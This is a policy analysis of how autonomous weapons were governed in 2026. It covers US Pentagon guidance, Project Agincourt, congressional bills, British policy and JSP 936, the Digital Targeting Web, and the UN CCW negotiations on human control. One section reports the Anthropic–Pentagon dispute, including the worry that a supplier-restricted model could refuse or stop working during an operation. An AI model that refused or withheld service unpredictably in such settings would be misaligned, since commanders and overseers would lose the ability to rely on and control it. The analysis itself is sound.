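In a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The correction also removed a line about coordinating a fielding review with a deputy general counsel for uncrewed systems.

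Much of this is sensible. Testing the same jammer again for the same purpose may reveal nothing new, and a base without defences is also at risk. Many counter-drone systems do not choose their own targets, and the memo leaves the rules for using them in place. The memo does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety, according to a release carried in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

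The risk is greater for the systems that do choose targets. Many of them will fall under the exemption for local defence, so the senior officials will never examine them, which makes the ordinary legal and safety reviews more important. A reviewer with doubts now has ten days to resolve them, and must justify a refusal in writing to a task force whose job is to get counter-drone systems into use. Software updates also make it hard to tell whether two systems are the same. The rule against repeated safety reviews works only if somebody checks whether an update has created a new risk.

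### Project Agincourt and testing in combat

Two days after signing the counter-drone memo, Hegseth announced a new four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to expand the use of autonomous and robotic systems. A one-year effort called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command. Hegseth said the military would use realistic exercises and, when possible, combat to test autonomous systems and decide which to expand, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

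Owen West and Max Strasiser, who run the project, repeated the idea in a letter of 19 October. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine "which systems scale, and which are cut". They also promised not to declare systems "ready on paper".

Combat can reveal weaknesses that no test range will, because a real enemy chooses the tactics. Soldiers who use the equipment may also notice a confusing display sooner than a programme office would. But testing in combat exposes civilians and friendly troops to faults that earlier tests might have found. Combat results can also be misleading if units count the targets they destroy but cannot reliably find out whom they hit by mistake.

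The 2023 directive offers some protection here. It defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, even as a prototype, and distinguishes this from testing, exercises and experiments. An autonomous weapon that soldiers fire at an enemy is in operational use, even if its sponsors call the mission a test. It should therefore need the second senior review, unless it is exempt or has a waiver. A new directive could change the definition of fielding.

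*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November. Under the memo, the Pentagon will send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin work by 1 October 2027. West and Strasiser planned to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by the end of December. If Congress does not act, they wrote, the defence secretary can delegate the powers he already has.

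A Senate proposal would also authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems and give it authority over operational testing, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Testers inside the command would know its needs well, but they would report to commanders whose task is to field more of these weapons. This makes an independent chief tester more important.

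### Ultimate human responsibility

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules for autonomous weapons on 10 June 2026 as part of its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and end its attack. The weapon would need a fail-safe that allows manual control, and would have to record how it selected its targets.

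The draft would also turn the directive's senior review into law, set up a register of failures and near misses, and ban the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so the draft does not aim to discourage autonomous weapons. The draft had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June.

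Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy pilot, proposed a stricter check. His *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* would require the chief tester to certify any weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision before the armed forces could field it. The committee borrowed much of Kelly's text, but its draft keeps the directive's existing review.

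| | 2023 directive | Kelly's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves fielding | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The chief tester must certify the weapon |
| Testing against an enemy | Realistic tests against adaptive opponents | An independent team must also try to jam, deceive and manipulate the weapon |
| After a change | Checks on safety features; new senior review if the weapon differs substantially | Retesting after any significant software update or change of environment |
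| Waiver | Deputy secretary, for urgent military need | None |
| Public standards | None required | Chief tester publishes testing standards within 18 months |

The bill would make a testing official responsible for the decision, and a defence secretary could not change the rule alone. Its register would include cases in which a weapon picked the wrong target but did not fire. These cases reveal a fault before it kills anyone. Kelly's bill would also require operators to practise identifying targets without the machine, and would let them report doubts without fear of reprisal.

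The bill's requirements for human control are looser than its title suggests. Operators must be able to supervise and stop a weapon only "when appropriate given system design" and to the maximum extent practicable. A munition that nobody can recall might satisfy these clauses because its design makes recall inappropriate. The chief tester would have to decide whether it still allows for ultimate human responsibility.

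Certification would also require money and staff. Testers may need thousands of independent trials to demonstrate a low error rate, and more after each significant update. If Congress adopted Kelly's rule but accepted the proposed budget cut, the chief tester could delay weapons or certify them on less evidence. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be outdated within six months. That is a reason to leave technical standards to testers, who can revise them, but it does not affect the case for a law on who must sign off.

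### Whether a developer may limit use

The AI company Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use its Claude models for weapons development, intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and the company refused.

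Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon feared that a model restricted by its maker might stop working during an operation. The Pentagon's doubts grew after Anthropic raised concerns about the use of its model Claude in an overseas operation, which press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026.

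In March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude from their systems and barred contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic challenged both designations, and the courts reached different results.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and she blocked a wider ban across the government, as The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* reported. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

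The law in the second case covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that Congress meant sabotage and similar hostile acts, not the company's open training of Claude to refuse certain tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority accepted that the law in the California case does require a bad motive, because it refers to an "adversary". After the ruling, Anthropic said it was considering its options, including a review by the full appeals court.

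The September ruling lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose product refuses tasks that the Pentagon considers lawful and necessary. It does not prevent a company from asking for limits in a contract or decide whether Claude is fit to control a weapon.

Both sides have a point about control. A commander who relies on software needs to know what it will do, and a refusal that the supplier adds later could be as dangerous as any other unexpected failure. But developers often know a model's weaknesses best, and Heather Roff and Richard Moyes argued in 2016 that designers should supply limits on where a weapon can be used. A limit the buyer has tested is much less of a problem for a commander than one the supplier can change during a war, so the Pentagon's objection to changes after delivery is stronger than its objection to limits it knew about before buying.

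NSPM-11 largely settles the question in the government's favour for future contracts. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which troops depend, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though this requirement can be waived for up to a year. The wording leaves unclear whether government approval could permit all of these acts or only modifications. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, applies the approval condition to disabling and degrading a system as well.

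The practical effect will depend on individual contracts, as Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, thinks Congress should limit how the government uses AI, because the memorandum does not settle whether developers, the president or the courts may do so. For now, a developer that considers a model unfit to choose targets can warn the Pentagon or decline the contract, but it can build in a lasting restriction only if the Pentagon agrees.

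## 2022 to 2026: British policy

British policy, like American policy, does not require a person to approve each attack, but ministers promise "context-appropriate human involvement". Computer Weekly's *Minister refuses to rule out fully autonomous lethal weapons* reports that Baroness Goldie, then a defence minister, used the phrase in November 2021 when members of the House of Lords asked whether a person would always take part in lethal decisions. Ministers have kept using it under several prime ministers and after a change of governing party, while the armed forces have planned to automate more of the work of finding and striking targets.

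### What the 2022 policy requires

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) made "context-appropriate human involvement" official policy for weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Human involvement can mean that somebody supervises the weapon in real time, or that people control it in advance by setting its operational parameters. The ministry argues that constant supervision can needlessly limit a weapon's performance. It gives the example of a ship whose defences may have to fire at incoming hypersonic missiles before anyone could react.

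That is an easy case, much like the Phalanx in open water. But the policy does not restrict preset parameters to defence, to targets without people in them, or to places without civilians, and it does not specify how narrow they must be. Officials decide case by case how much autonomy a weapon may have and what kind of control it needs.

The policy is firmer about responsibility. Somebody must be responsible for each element of a system from development to disposal. The duty holder, the person who formally answers for the system's risks, should accept it only if satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to those risks.

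The same document says that Britain has no "fully autonomous weapon systems" and does not intend to develop them. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the UK Government defined such weapons as ones that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. Under that definition, the commitment does not by itself rule out weapons that choose their own targets.

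A munition that searches an area for hostile radars and cannot be recalled is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's directive. It is not necessarily "fully autonomous" in the British sense, because people chose its signal library, search area and time limit. If officials judged those choices sufficient for the circumstances, Britain could build it without breaking its promise not to build fully autonomous weapons. One ministerial answer, published by Parallel Parliament, repeats the promise and then describes what Britain will do "when deploying autonomous weapon systems".

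In June 2023 the former cabinet minister Theresa Villiers asked for a simpler commitment, that weapons would always be under direct human control. Anews' *UK minister* (2023) reported that the defence minister James Cartlidge answered with the phrase and the promise.

### The Lords ask for a definition

A House of Lords committee examined the policy in *Proceed with Caution*, published on 1 December 2023. Article 36 (2023) had told the committee that the government should answer specific questions about what the phrase entails. The committee found the idea hard to define. It noted that whether people have enough control depends on how complex and transparent the system is, how well its operator is trained, and when, where and for how long it is used.

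The committee recommended human control at every stage of a weapon's life cycle, especially in selecting and attacking targets. It also wanted the government to define a "fully" autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can find targets and attack them with lethal force without further input from its operator. The radar munition would meet that definition, whatever limits people had set before launch.

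The UK government refused to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons. *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) gave two main reasons. The first was that campaigners and other governments might use the definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons. The second was that a definition based on what a weapon can do would ignore controls elsewhere in its life cycle, so it could cover a system that its users never allow to act autonomously.

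The second objection is partly valid for weapons with several modes, such as Patriot. But a definition does not have to lead to a ban. The Pentagon has defined autonomous weapons since 2012, and its directive prohibits none of them.

The government's reply explained the phrase more fully than the 2022 policy had. The government said the context includes the weapon's purpose, its surroundings, the likely threats and the risks of its behaviour. A fight at sea or high-speed air defence might justify more autonomy than fighting in a crowded city. Human involvement occurs wherever qualified people use their judgement to "influence, direct or limit" the system's behaviour. The government gave as examples testing and operator training before use, targeting procedures and monitoring during use, and investigations and software updates afterwards.

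Like Britain's 2018 paper on touchpoints, the list sets no minimum for any stage. Yet Computer Weekly's *Lords split over UK government approach to autonomous weapons* reported that the defence minister, the Earl of Minto, told the Lords in April 2024 that the ministry would always have context-appropriate involvement "and, therefore, meaningful human control". When Article 36 proposed meaningful human control in 2013, it required adequate information and a human judgement for each attack. Minto's conclusion follows only if the involvement that officials consider appropriate always provides both, which the policy does not require.

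### Who is responsible under JSP 936

In September 2022 a parliamentarian asked how officers would know which weapons and practices "context-appropriate human involvement" allowed, according to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022). In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence published detailed rules in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which covers everything from personnel software to weapons. For every agreed use, each project must state where context-appropriate human involvement occurs and who is ultimately responsible. If the use changes, the project must re-examine both.

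| Stage | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| Start of a project | The team assesses ethical risks, and the rating determines who must approve the project. |
| Training data | Named people are responsible for matters such as whether the data are correct. |
| Testing | Testers try the system throughout its approved conditions and at their limits. They must also show that it behaves safely outside them. |
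| Handover | The receiving organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer must understand and accept the risk. |
| Use | Staff monitor the system's performance and surroundings. If it behaves unacceptably, they must take it out of use until a review. |
| Update | Testers check the old behaviour as well as the new, in case retraining has damaged something that worked. |

By 2025 each major defence organisation had appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*. These officers make sure that their organisations have the right procedures, and each organisation's board must send the ministry a yearly statement of ethical assurance. The rules also require an analysis of how tasks are divided between people and machines, so that people remain in control of the system's effects and accountable for them.

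This improves on the 2022 policy because an inquiry into why a munition attacked a water tanker could ask for the names of the people who approved the training data and accepted the risk at handover.

The rules are weaker as a check before an attack. The most serious risks go to one of the ministry's top civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers, while minor ones stay within the organisation. But assessors rate the risk that would remain if all the safeguards worked as intended. A munition might, for example, rely on satellite navigation to stay inside a boundary beyond which it would be dangerous. If assessors assume that it will stay inside, it may get a lower risk rating and less senior scrutiny, even if jamming could cause it to leave.

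JSP 936 does not list acceptable and unacceptable systems, because the ministry judges a system by how it works and expects that most ideas could be made to comply. The covering note calls the rules an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply must understand the risk and plan how to do so.

The rules on data may soon matter more. In August 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). Real battlefield images should be more useful than images staged on a test range, but they come from one war and mostly show one enemy's equipment. JSP 936 requires a Responsible AI Senior Officer to be satisfied that foreign data meet British policy.

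### Taking the human out of the loop

In February 2026 the government began to review the regulation of uncrewed and autonomous military systems, which it said must be "fit for the current era of threat". In late May the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported the review and a push by some officials to make human involvement optional. The review covers uncrewed systems in general, many of which carry no weapons, so it does not by itself show that the government plans to drop the phrase.

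Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the newspaper that there must be a human in the loop, but that Britain needed "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required", because its adversaries would not care about having one. He also said that some British missiles can already fly forward, identify targets and strike them.

Carns insisted that this was consistent with existing policy, and the text of the 2022 policy supports him. It never required a human in the loop, and people who set a missile's parameters are still involved in its use. Some officials reportedly wanted to make human involvement itself optional, which would violate the policy. The two proposals are easy to confuse because ministers have often answered questions about human approval with a phrase that does not require such approval.

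No British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions, but Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, said that doing so could put "significant pressure" on the legal rules about responsibility, foreseeability and the protection of civilians.

### Asgard and the Digital Targeting Web

The Army's Project Asgard uses AI to connect sensors with artillery, rockets and other weapons so that commanders can find and strike targets faster. The Army wants the project to make its forces "ten times more lethal", according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that had won places on a framework for the work. Computer Weekly lists Oracle, BT and Deloitte among them.

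Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* reported that the ministry had invited bids for software for the "Decide" element of targeting, where a commander would normally judge what the sensors have found and what to do about it. The software might only organise the evidence for that judgement, or it might rank the targets and recommend attacks.

JSP 936 requires project teams to state who is involved and where, but outsiders still cannot tell which targeting systems, if any, the British phrase would rule out. Drone Wars UK, which campaigns on armed drones, calls the phrase "vague to the point of meaninglessness", which is a little too harsh now that the JSP 936 requirement exists.

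Asgard is the Army's part of the Digital Targeting Web, a set of connected systems for all the armed forces. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, describes three components: sensors that detect threats, "deciders" that analyse them and choose a response, and "effectors" that carry it out. The government announced £1 billion for the web in 2025 and promised a basic version in 2026 and full delivery in 2027. *Making Sense of Britain’s Digital Targeting Web*, by the London defence think tank RUSI, questions whether delivery is assured and points to a shortage of measures of success.

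The UK Government's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) sets out for companies what the Ministry of Defence wants to buy. The targeting web must automatically identify targets from all available sources and present them to users. Designers should "assume automation" and write policies into software, but humans must stay in the loop and validate what the AI produces. The document carelessly describes humans as "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions", though the ministry presumably meant to describe the AI.

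### Autonomous by default, human by exception

Slides about the Digital Targeting Web, released in November 2026 and covered by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, describe targeting as "autonomous by default, human by exception". Targeting includes much more than firing. If the slogan covers only moving data and preparing options, a person can still authorise every strike, as the challenge book expects. If it covers the whole process, people would handle only the cases that software flagged for them.

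An example from POST shows the difference. A radar detects a suspected enemy tank, a reconnaissance drone confirms its position, and the system matches the tank to the best weapon nearby. The example ends there, without specifying who orders the attack. The right-hand column below shows how the process might work if the slogan applied to all of it.

| Step | Human in the loop | Human by exception |
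|---|---|---|
| The radar detects something | Software alerts a commander, who sends the drone | Software sends the drone |
| The drone observes it | A person judges whether it is an enemy tank | Software accepts a good enough match and refers doubtful ones |
| Choice of weapon | Software suggests, and the commander chooses | Software chooses from a permitted list |
| Attack | The commander authorises it | Software orders it unless a rule requires a person or somebody intervenes |

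In the second version, people make most of their decisions before the radar detects anything. They choose the kinds of target, the area, the permitted weapons and how close a match must be. They also decide what counts as an exception, which may be the most important choice because it determines which attacks anyone will look at.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the web proposes 1,000 targets and refers the 100 most doubtful to people. If 1 per cent of the other 900 are wrong, nine mistaken attacks go ahead without review, even if the reviewers make no errors. A rule based on the software's own confidence would also leave convincing decoys unreviewed, so it would be safer to refer cases on other grounds, such as whether the attack is in a town.

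JSP 936 suggests more human review than the slogan does. It recommends, but does not require, that an expert check an AI's output whenever that output supports an important or risky decision. An attack is surely such a decision, so a human check would be the default for attacks if the ministry followed the recommendation.

Automation would also affect the control exercised before weapons are used. The challenge book calls for software that continuously reviews updates to the web, so that duty holders can understand a change without "long and process driven assurance". This could reveal faults sooner than occasional inspections would. But a duty holder who relied on an automated review of automated targeting would need an independent way to check whether the review was sound.

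The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy describes its AI ethics panel as an informal advisory body without decision-making powers, chaired by a senior ministry official. Its members then included Richard Moyes of Article 36 and Merel Ekelhof, who had argued for looking at control across the whole military organisation. The panel helped write the ministry's ethical principles but had no part in its policy on autonomous weapons. In its 2024 reply to the House of Lords, the government listed the panel among the places where it hears different views on such weapons.

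In an answer to Parliament reported in early December 2026, Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, again promised context-appropriate human involvement and legal, safety and control safeguards. According to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*, Pollard said people must remain responsible and accountable for decisions to use force, and that weapons that detect, select and engage targets must provide for human involvement. He also confirmed that Britain had joined the consensus at the United Nations on preparing a new instrument, which could be a binding protocol. Britain had previously maintained that existing law was enough.

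## 2024 to 2026: the United Nations text on control

While the United States and Britain were rewriting their own rules, they also worked on a common text with Russia, China and the other parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In September 2026 the parties agreed that the lawful use of autonomous weapons requires "control and human judgement". They accepted that people can exercise this control indirectly, before the weapon acts. But the final version left out several safeguards that would have made control in advance more dependable.

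### A forum in which one state can block

The CCW's 128 parties regulate particular weapons by adding protocols to the convention. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new measure, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* points out. In November 2023 they asked their expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature, so the group had to write the contents of an agreement without knowing whether it would be binding.

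The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined states' proposals in a "rolling text" that he revised over two and a half years. He later told a preparatory meeting that the group had met formally for 30 days in all, with many informal consultations between sessions, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

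The consensus rule lets any government block the wording, but it is also a reason many governments want to keep the talks in this forum. South Korea told the same meeting that the work would be effective only if all the major states took part. A treaty without the largest military powers would not bind the states with the biggest weapons programmes, but any text those powers accept has to allow the weapons they plan to build.

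### "Context-appropriate"

The July 2024 draft, quoted in Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), dealt with control and human judgement in separate sentences. The sentence on control called for control "with regard to weapon systems" but did not specify who or what would exercise it. By December 2025 the GGE on LAWS draft had combined the two as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Belgium later reminded other delegations that this wording was already a compromise, because it and many others had first asked for meaningful human control.

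The December draft required such judgement and control to ensure that both the use of a weapon and its effects comply with international law. States "should" achieve this through measures that include:

- operating the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations and due regard for ethics
- making sure that those responsible for using the weapon can anticipate and control its effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
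- preventing the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during use
- making sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or neutralise itself
- confining the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects"

Other provisions covered the weapons' life cycle. Under these, states should review new weapons, and review them again after changes that significantly affect how they identify, select or engage targets. States should also run realistic simulations, train operators and commanders, and take steps against biased data and automation bias. Designers and developers, as well as users, would have to take the rules on use into account.

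The draft set no figures for any of these limits, and much depended on what "context-appropriate" allowed. Human Rights Watch (2025) compared the phrase to an old defence of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area. Supporters often argued that these weapons would be safe to use against tanks in a desert, but states that acquired them repeatedly used them in cities and towns. Human Rights Watch thought the level of human judgement and control should determine which contexts are appropriate, not the other way round.

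Article 36 was less worried about the phrase. It called such terms an "overarching shorthand" that needs specific rules to give it substance, and thought the rolling text was supplying those rules, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. This is a good answer if the specific rules survive, but without them governments can interpret the shorthand to suit weapons they already have.

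### The question of indirect control

In 2025 the chair circulated a background paper on the phrase and on the functions a weapon uses to select and attack targets (listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). He also asked delegations whether people could control a weapon indirectly, before it selects a target.

According to the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice*, France would ban weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. It held that "partially autonomous" weapons could remain under sufficient human control through measures taken across their life cycle. It wanted people to exercise judgement and control during development and programming, and when setting the limits within which a weapon operates.

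By the expert group's last session, which began on 31 August 2026, most of the delegations that addressed the question accepted some form of indirect control. The transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows Canada, Norway, Bulgaria and Denmark agreeing that people need not directly control a weapon throughout its use. Bangladesh and Nigeria could accept indirect control but warned that human involvement must not become remote, procedural or nominal. Sri Lanka objected to the word "indirectly", calling it a legal loophole that would reduce human control to programming before the mission or supervision from afar.

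The Red Cross told the session that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. By this standard, a munition that nobody can recall may still be under control if its users can anticipate what it will do where and when the attack takes place. They cannot rely on general facts about the weapon, such as its record on a test range, without considering the place and time of its use.

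Israel's delegate went further, arguing in a discussion of how to define an autonomous weapon that once the people planning an attack have determined specific targets, "the critical targeting judgment has already been made" (United Nations). This argument is convincing for a missile sent to a particular bunker, but less so for a target that can move into a crowd or surrender before the weapon arrives.

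### Why the order of the words mattered

For the last session the chair proposed reversing the phrase to "control and human judgment". The chair also proposed a new sentence stating that humans exercise such control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine from the attack's anticipated effects that the weapon's use will comply with international humanitarian law.

Israel had objected to the old order because it might suggest that people must keep controlling a weapon while it operates. Its delegate said people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Britain argued that human control is only one of the controls a state needs over its forces and their equipment. In its view, the judgement about what the law requires was the part that had to remain human.

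Pakistan replied that people also carry out every measure of control, including limiting the area and duration, setting the target profile and keeping the ability to deactivate the weapon. If the text attached "human" only to judgement, readers could take it to mean that a machine could control itself. Finland came close to that reading when it told the United Nations session that an autonomous weapon's "onboard intelligence and self-control" could abort an attack after its operators no longer could. The Harpy's preprogrammed break-off works this way.

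Norway also preferred the old order, which it already considered a major concession. It wanted the text to make clear that people must interpret the law, apply it to the facts, and then be able to direct and limit the weapon accordingly. China supported the old order too, arguing that human control should be the core of the provision and already includes judgement.

The new sentence addressed much of Pakistan's concern because it specified that humans exercise control. Greece accepted the reversal for that reason, although it would have preferred the original. The condition at the end of the sentence caused a more serious disagreement.

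### Whether a judgement at launch is enough

Norway read the words "provided they determine" as suggesting that a determination before activation is enough. It said this may be true in some cases but not all, because Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, and therefore to reassess when circumstances change. Pakistan feared that the determination would substitute for control. A state could satisfy the paragraph by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if it had no way to constrain what the weapon did next.

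Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore thought this would require constant human control, which it considered incompatible with autonomy and impossible in air defence, where a threat may be seconds away. Finland objected that every weapon has a point after which nobody can call off an attack.

Norway denied that Ireland's wording required constant control. Norway read it to mean that if the law requires a new judgement at some point, people must be able to apply the outcome of that judgement to the weapon then. Norway proposed its own version, which mentioned reassessment only where changing circumstances require it.

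The difference affects a munition that searches an area for hostile radars for two hours and cannot be recalled. Suppose the commander reasonably decides at noon that any strike will be lawful, and at one o'clock a convoy of refugees stops beside one of the radars. The noon decision could be enough under the chair's wording. Norway's wording would require the commander to have some way to act on the new facts, so the munition would be acceptable only where such a change was very unlikely, for example over a small area for a few minutes.

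Israel wanted to remove the human determination because it feared that the sentence required a decision about each use. It proposed that people exercise control directly or indirectly "provided that the use" of the weapon complies with the law. This wording does not specify how anyone would know beforehand that the use will comply. Norway's version is better because it connects the legal judgement to a practical ability to act on it, and it still allows air defence in which there is no time to reassess.

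The United States suggested a separate measure to address the concern that a long time can pass between a human judgement and the weapon's effects. Under this measure, people would redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement "to the extent feasible". But recall is never feasible for a munition bought without a radio link, so the measure would not affect such munitions unless it also applied to the choice of design.

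### Requirements or examples

Delegations also disagreed about whether the measures in the draft were obligations. The Red Cross and Belgium wanted them to be mandatory. The Red Cross pointed out that the measures set no maximum area or duration, so their details could already vary from case to case, and that they reflected how armed forces use existing weapons. Australia, Canada and Israel saw the measures as ways to comply with the law, and thought that whether a state needed them depended on the situation.

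The American delegation took a position between these two. It considered three measures always necessary under the existing rules on attacks: a responsible human chain of command, an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, and steps to limit harm to civilians. Other measures, such as deactivation, would depend on feasibility. The United States also objected to requiring deactivation "in a timely manner" and preferred a rule adapted from the CCW's protocol on mines, under which people would neutralise or deactivate a weapon when it no longer serves its military purpose. That rule would deal with munitions left in a field. But a weapon about to hit the wrong vehicle may still be serving its military purpose, so the separate clause on cancelling an engagement would have to cover that danger.

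China, like many advocates of a treaty, supported the phrase "human judgment and control", but it called the limits on scale, duration and area too restrictive and wanted to keep only the limit on types of target. This illustrates Rebecca Crootof's warning that states can endorse the same words about control while meaning different things. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, another Lieber Institute post, had observed that China's approach keeps a rhetorical commitment to human control but leaves ample room for interpretation.

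The chair had meanwhile removed the limit on the number of engagements, reasoning that "scale of operation" covered it. Denmark welcomed the removal. Nigeria, Norway and the Red Cross asked for the limit to be restored because it gave commanders more concrete guidance. Norway said that if a weapon must get a new authorisation after a set number of engagements, its results are more likely to stay in line with the commander's intent. The limit would also contain the damage if a weapon kept making the same error.

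Ukraine, whose forces use AI-guided drones, warned against leaving "control" undefined. Its delegate accepted that governments sometimes avoid definitions deliberately, but said they should do so "with our eyes open". The delegate also opposed deleting the criteria that gave the term some meaning.

### What the adopted report left out

The group adopted its report by consensus, officially on 4 September. The chair had asked delegations to "stop the clock" and come back at 7.30 that evening, and they finished in the early hours of the next day.

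Before that break, in a meeting that the United Nations transcribed, the chair explained how the group understood its definition of an autonomous weapon. The definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on its purpose or primary function. The chair also clarified that the exception for a "specific group of targets" refers to a group that people have identified themselves, not a category from which the weapon picks objects. A munition sent to find any hostile radar is therefore autonomous, as it is under the Pentagon's 2023 directive. The definition also covers weapons that can select targets but whose users never let them, which Britain had objected to in 2024.

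Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists several deletions from the final text. France named other missing elements at the preparatory meeting the following week. Together with the chair's summary, these accounts show how the adopted report differs from the December 2025 draft.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
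| Basic requirement | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement", with control exercised directly or indirectly |
| Law to be upheld | International law, in particular international humanitarian law | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Removed |
| Design and development | Designers and developers must take the rules into account | References removed |
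| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Not mentioned as such; added by July 2026 | Removed |
| Changes the weapon makes to its mission parameters | No significant change without human intervention | No limit, according to France |
| Reviews after modification | Needed if targeting functions or anticipated effects change significantly | Missing, according to France |

Human Rights Watch says the second change narrows the text to international humanitarian law alone. The chair's summary uses the broader phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict", which the United States had proposed. Norway thought that phrase would include human rights law to the extent that it applies in war, so the change may narrow the text less than Human Rights Watch suggests.

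The last four deletions in the table matter most for control in advance. People who control a weapon through its design and the limits set before launch need to know that the design is predictable, that an update has not changed the weapon's behaviour, and that the weapon will not alter its own limits. The report allows indirect control but omits specific safeguards on each point.

The later text keeps some relevant provisions. The chair listed measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life cycle and a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects it will have in different circumstances. Turkey's statement before adoption indicates that ordinary legal reviews also remained. A government acting in good faith could infer from these provisions that it should retest a weapon after retraining its software, but the earlier draft would have made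 this harder to overlook.

Another limit had been removed before the final session. According to the ICRC's August working paper, earlier drafts restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. The December draft itself used a less precise term, "military objects". The ICRC asked the group to restore the restriction and add a ban on weapons that target people. It warned that such weapons could spread to police forces, which may use force only when absolutely necessary, and to criminals and armed groups.

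### Who asked for the deletions

Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. Austria told the preparatory meeting that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. It regretted the removal of important paragraphs and said the outcome was well below its expectations. Switzerland and Panama also expressed regret, and Panama mentioned the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control.

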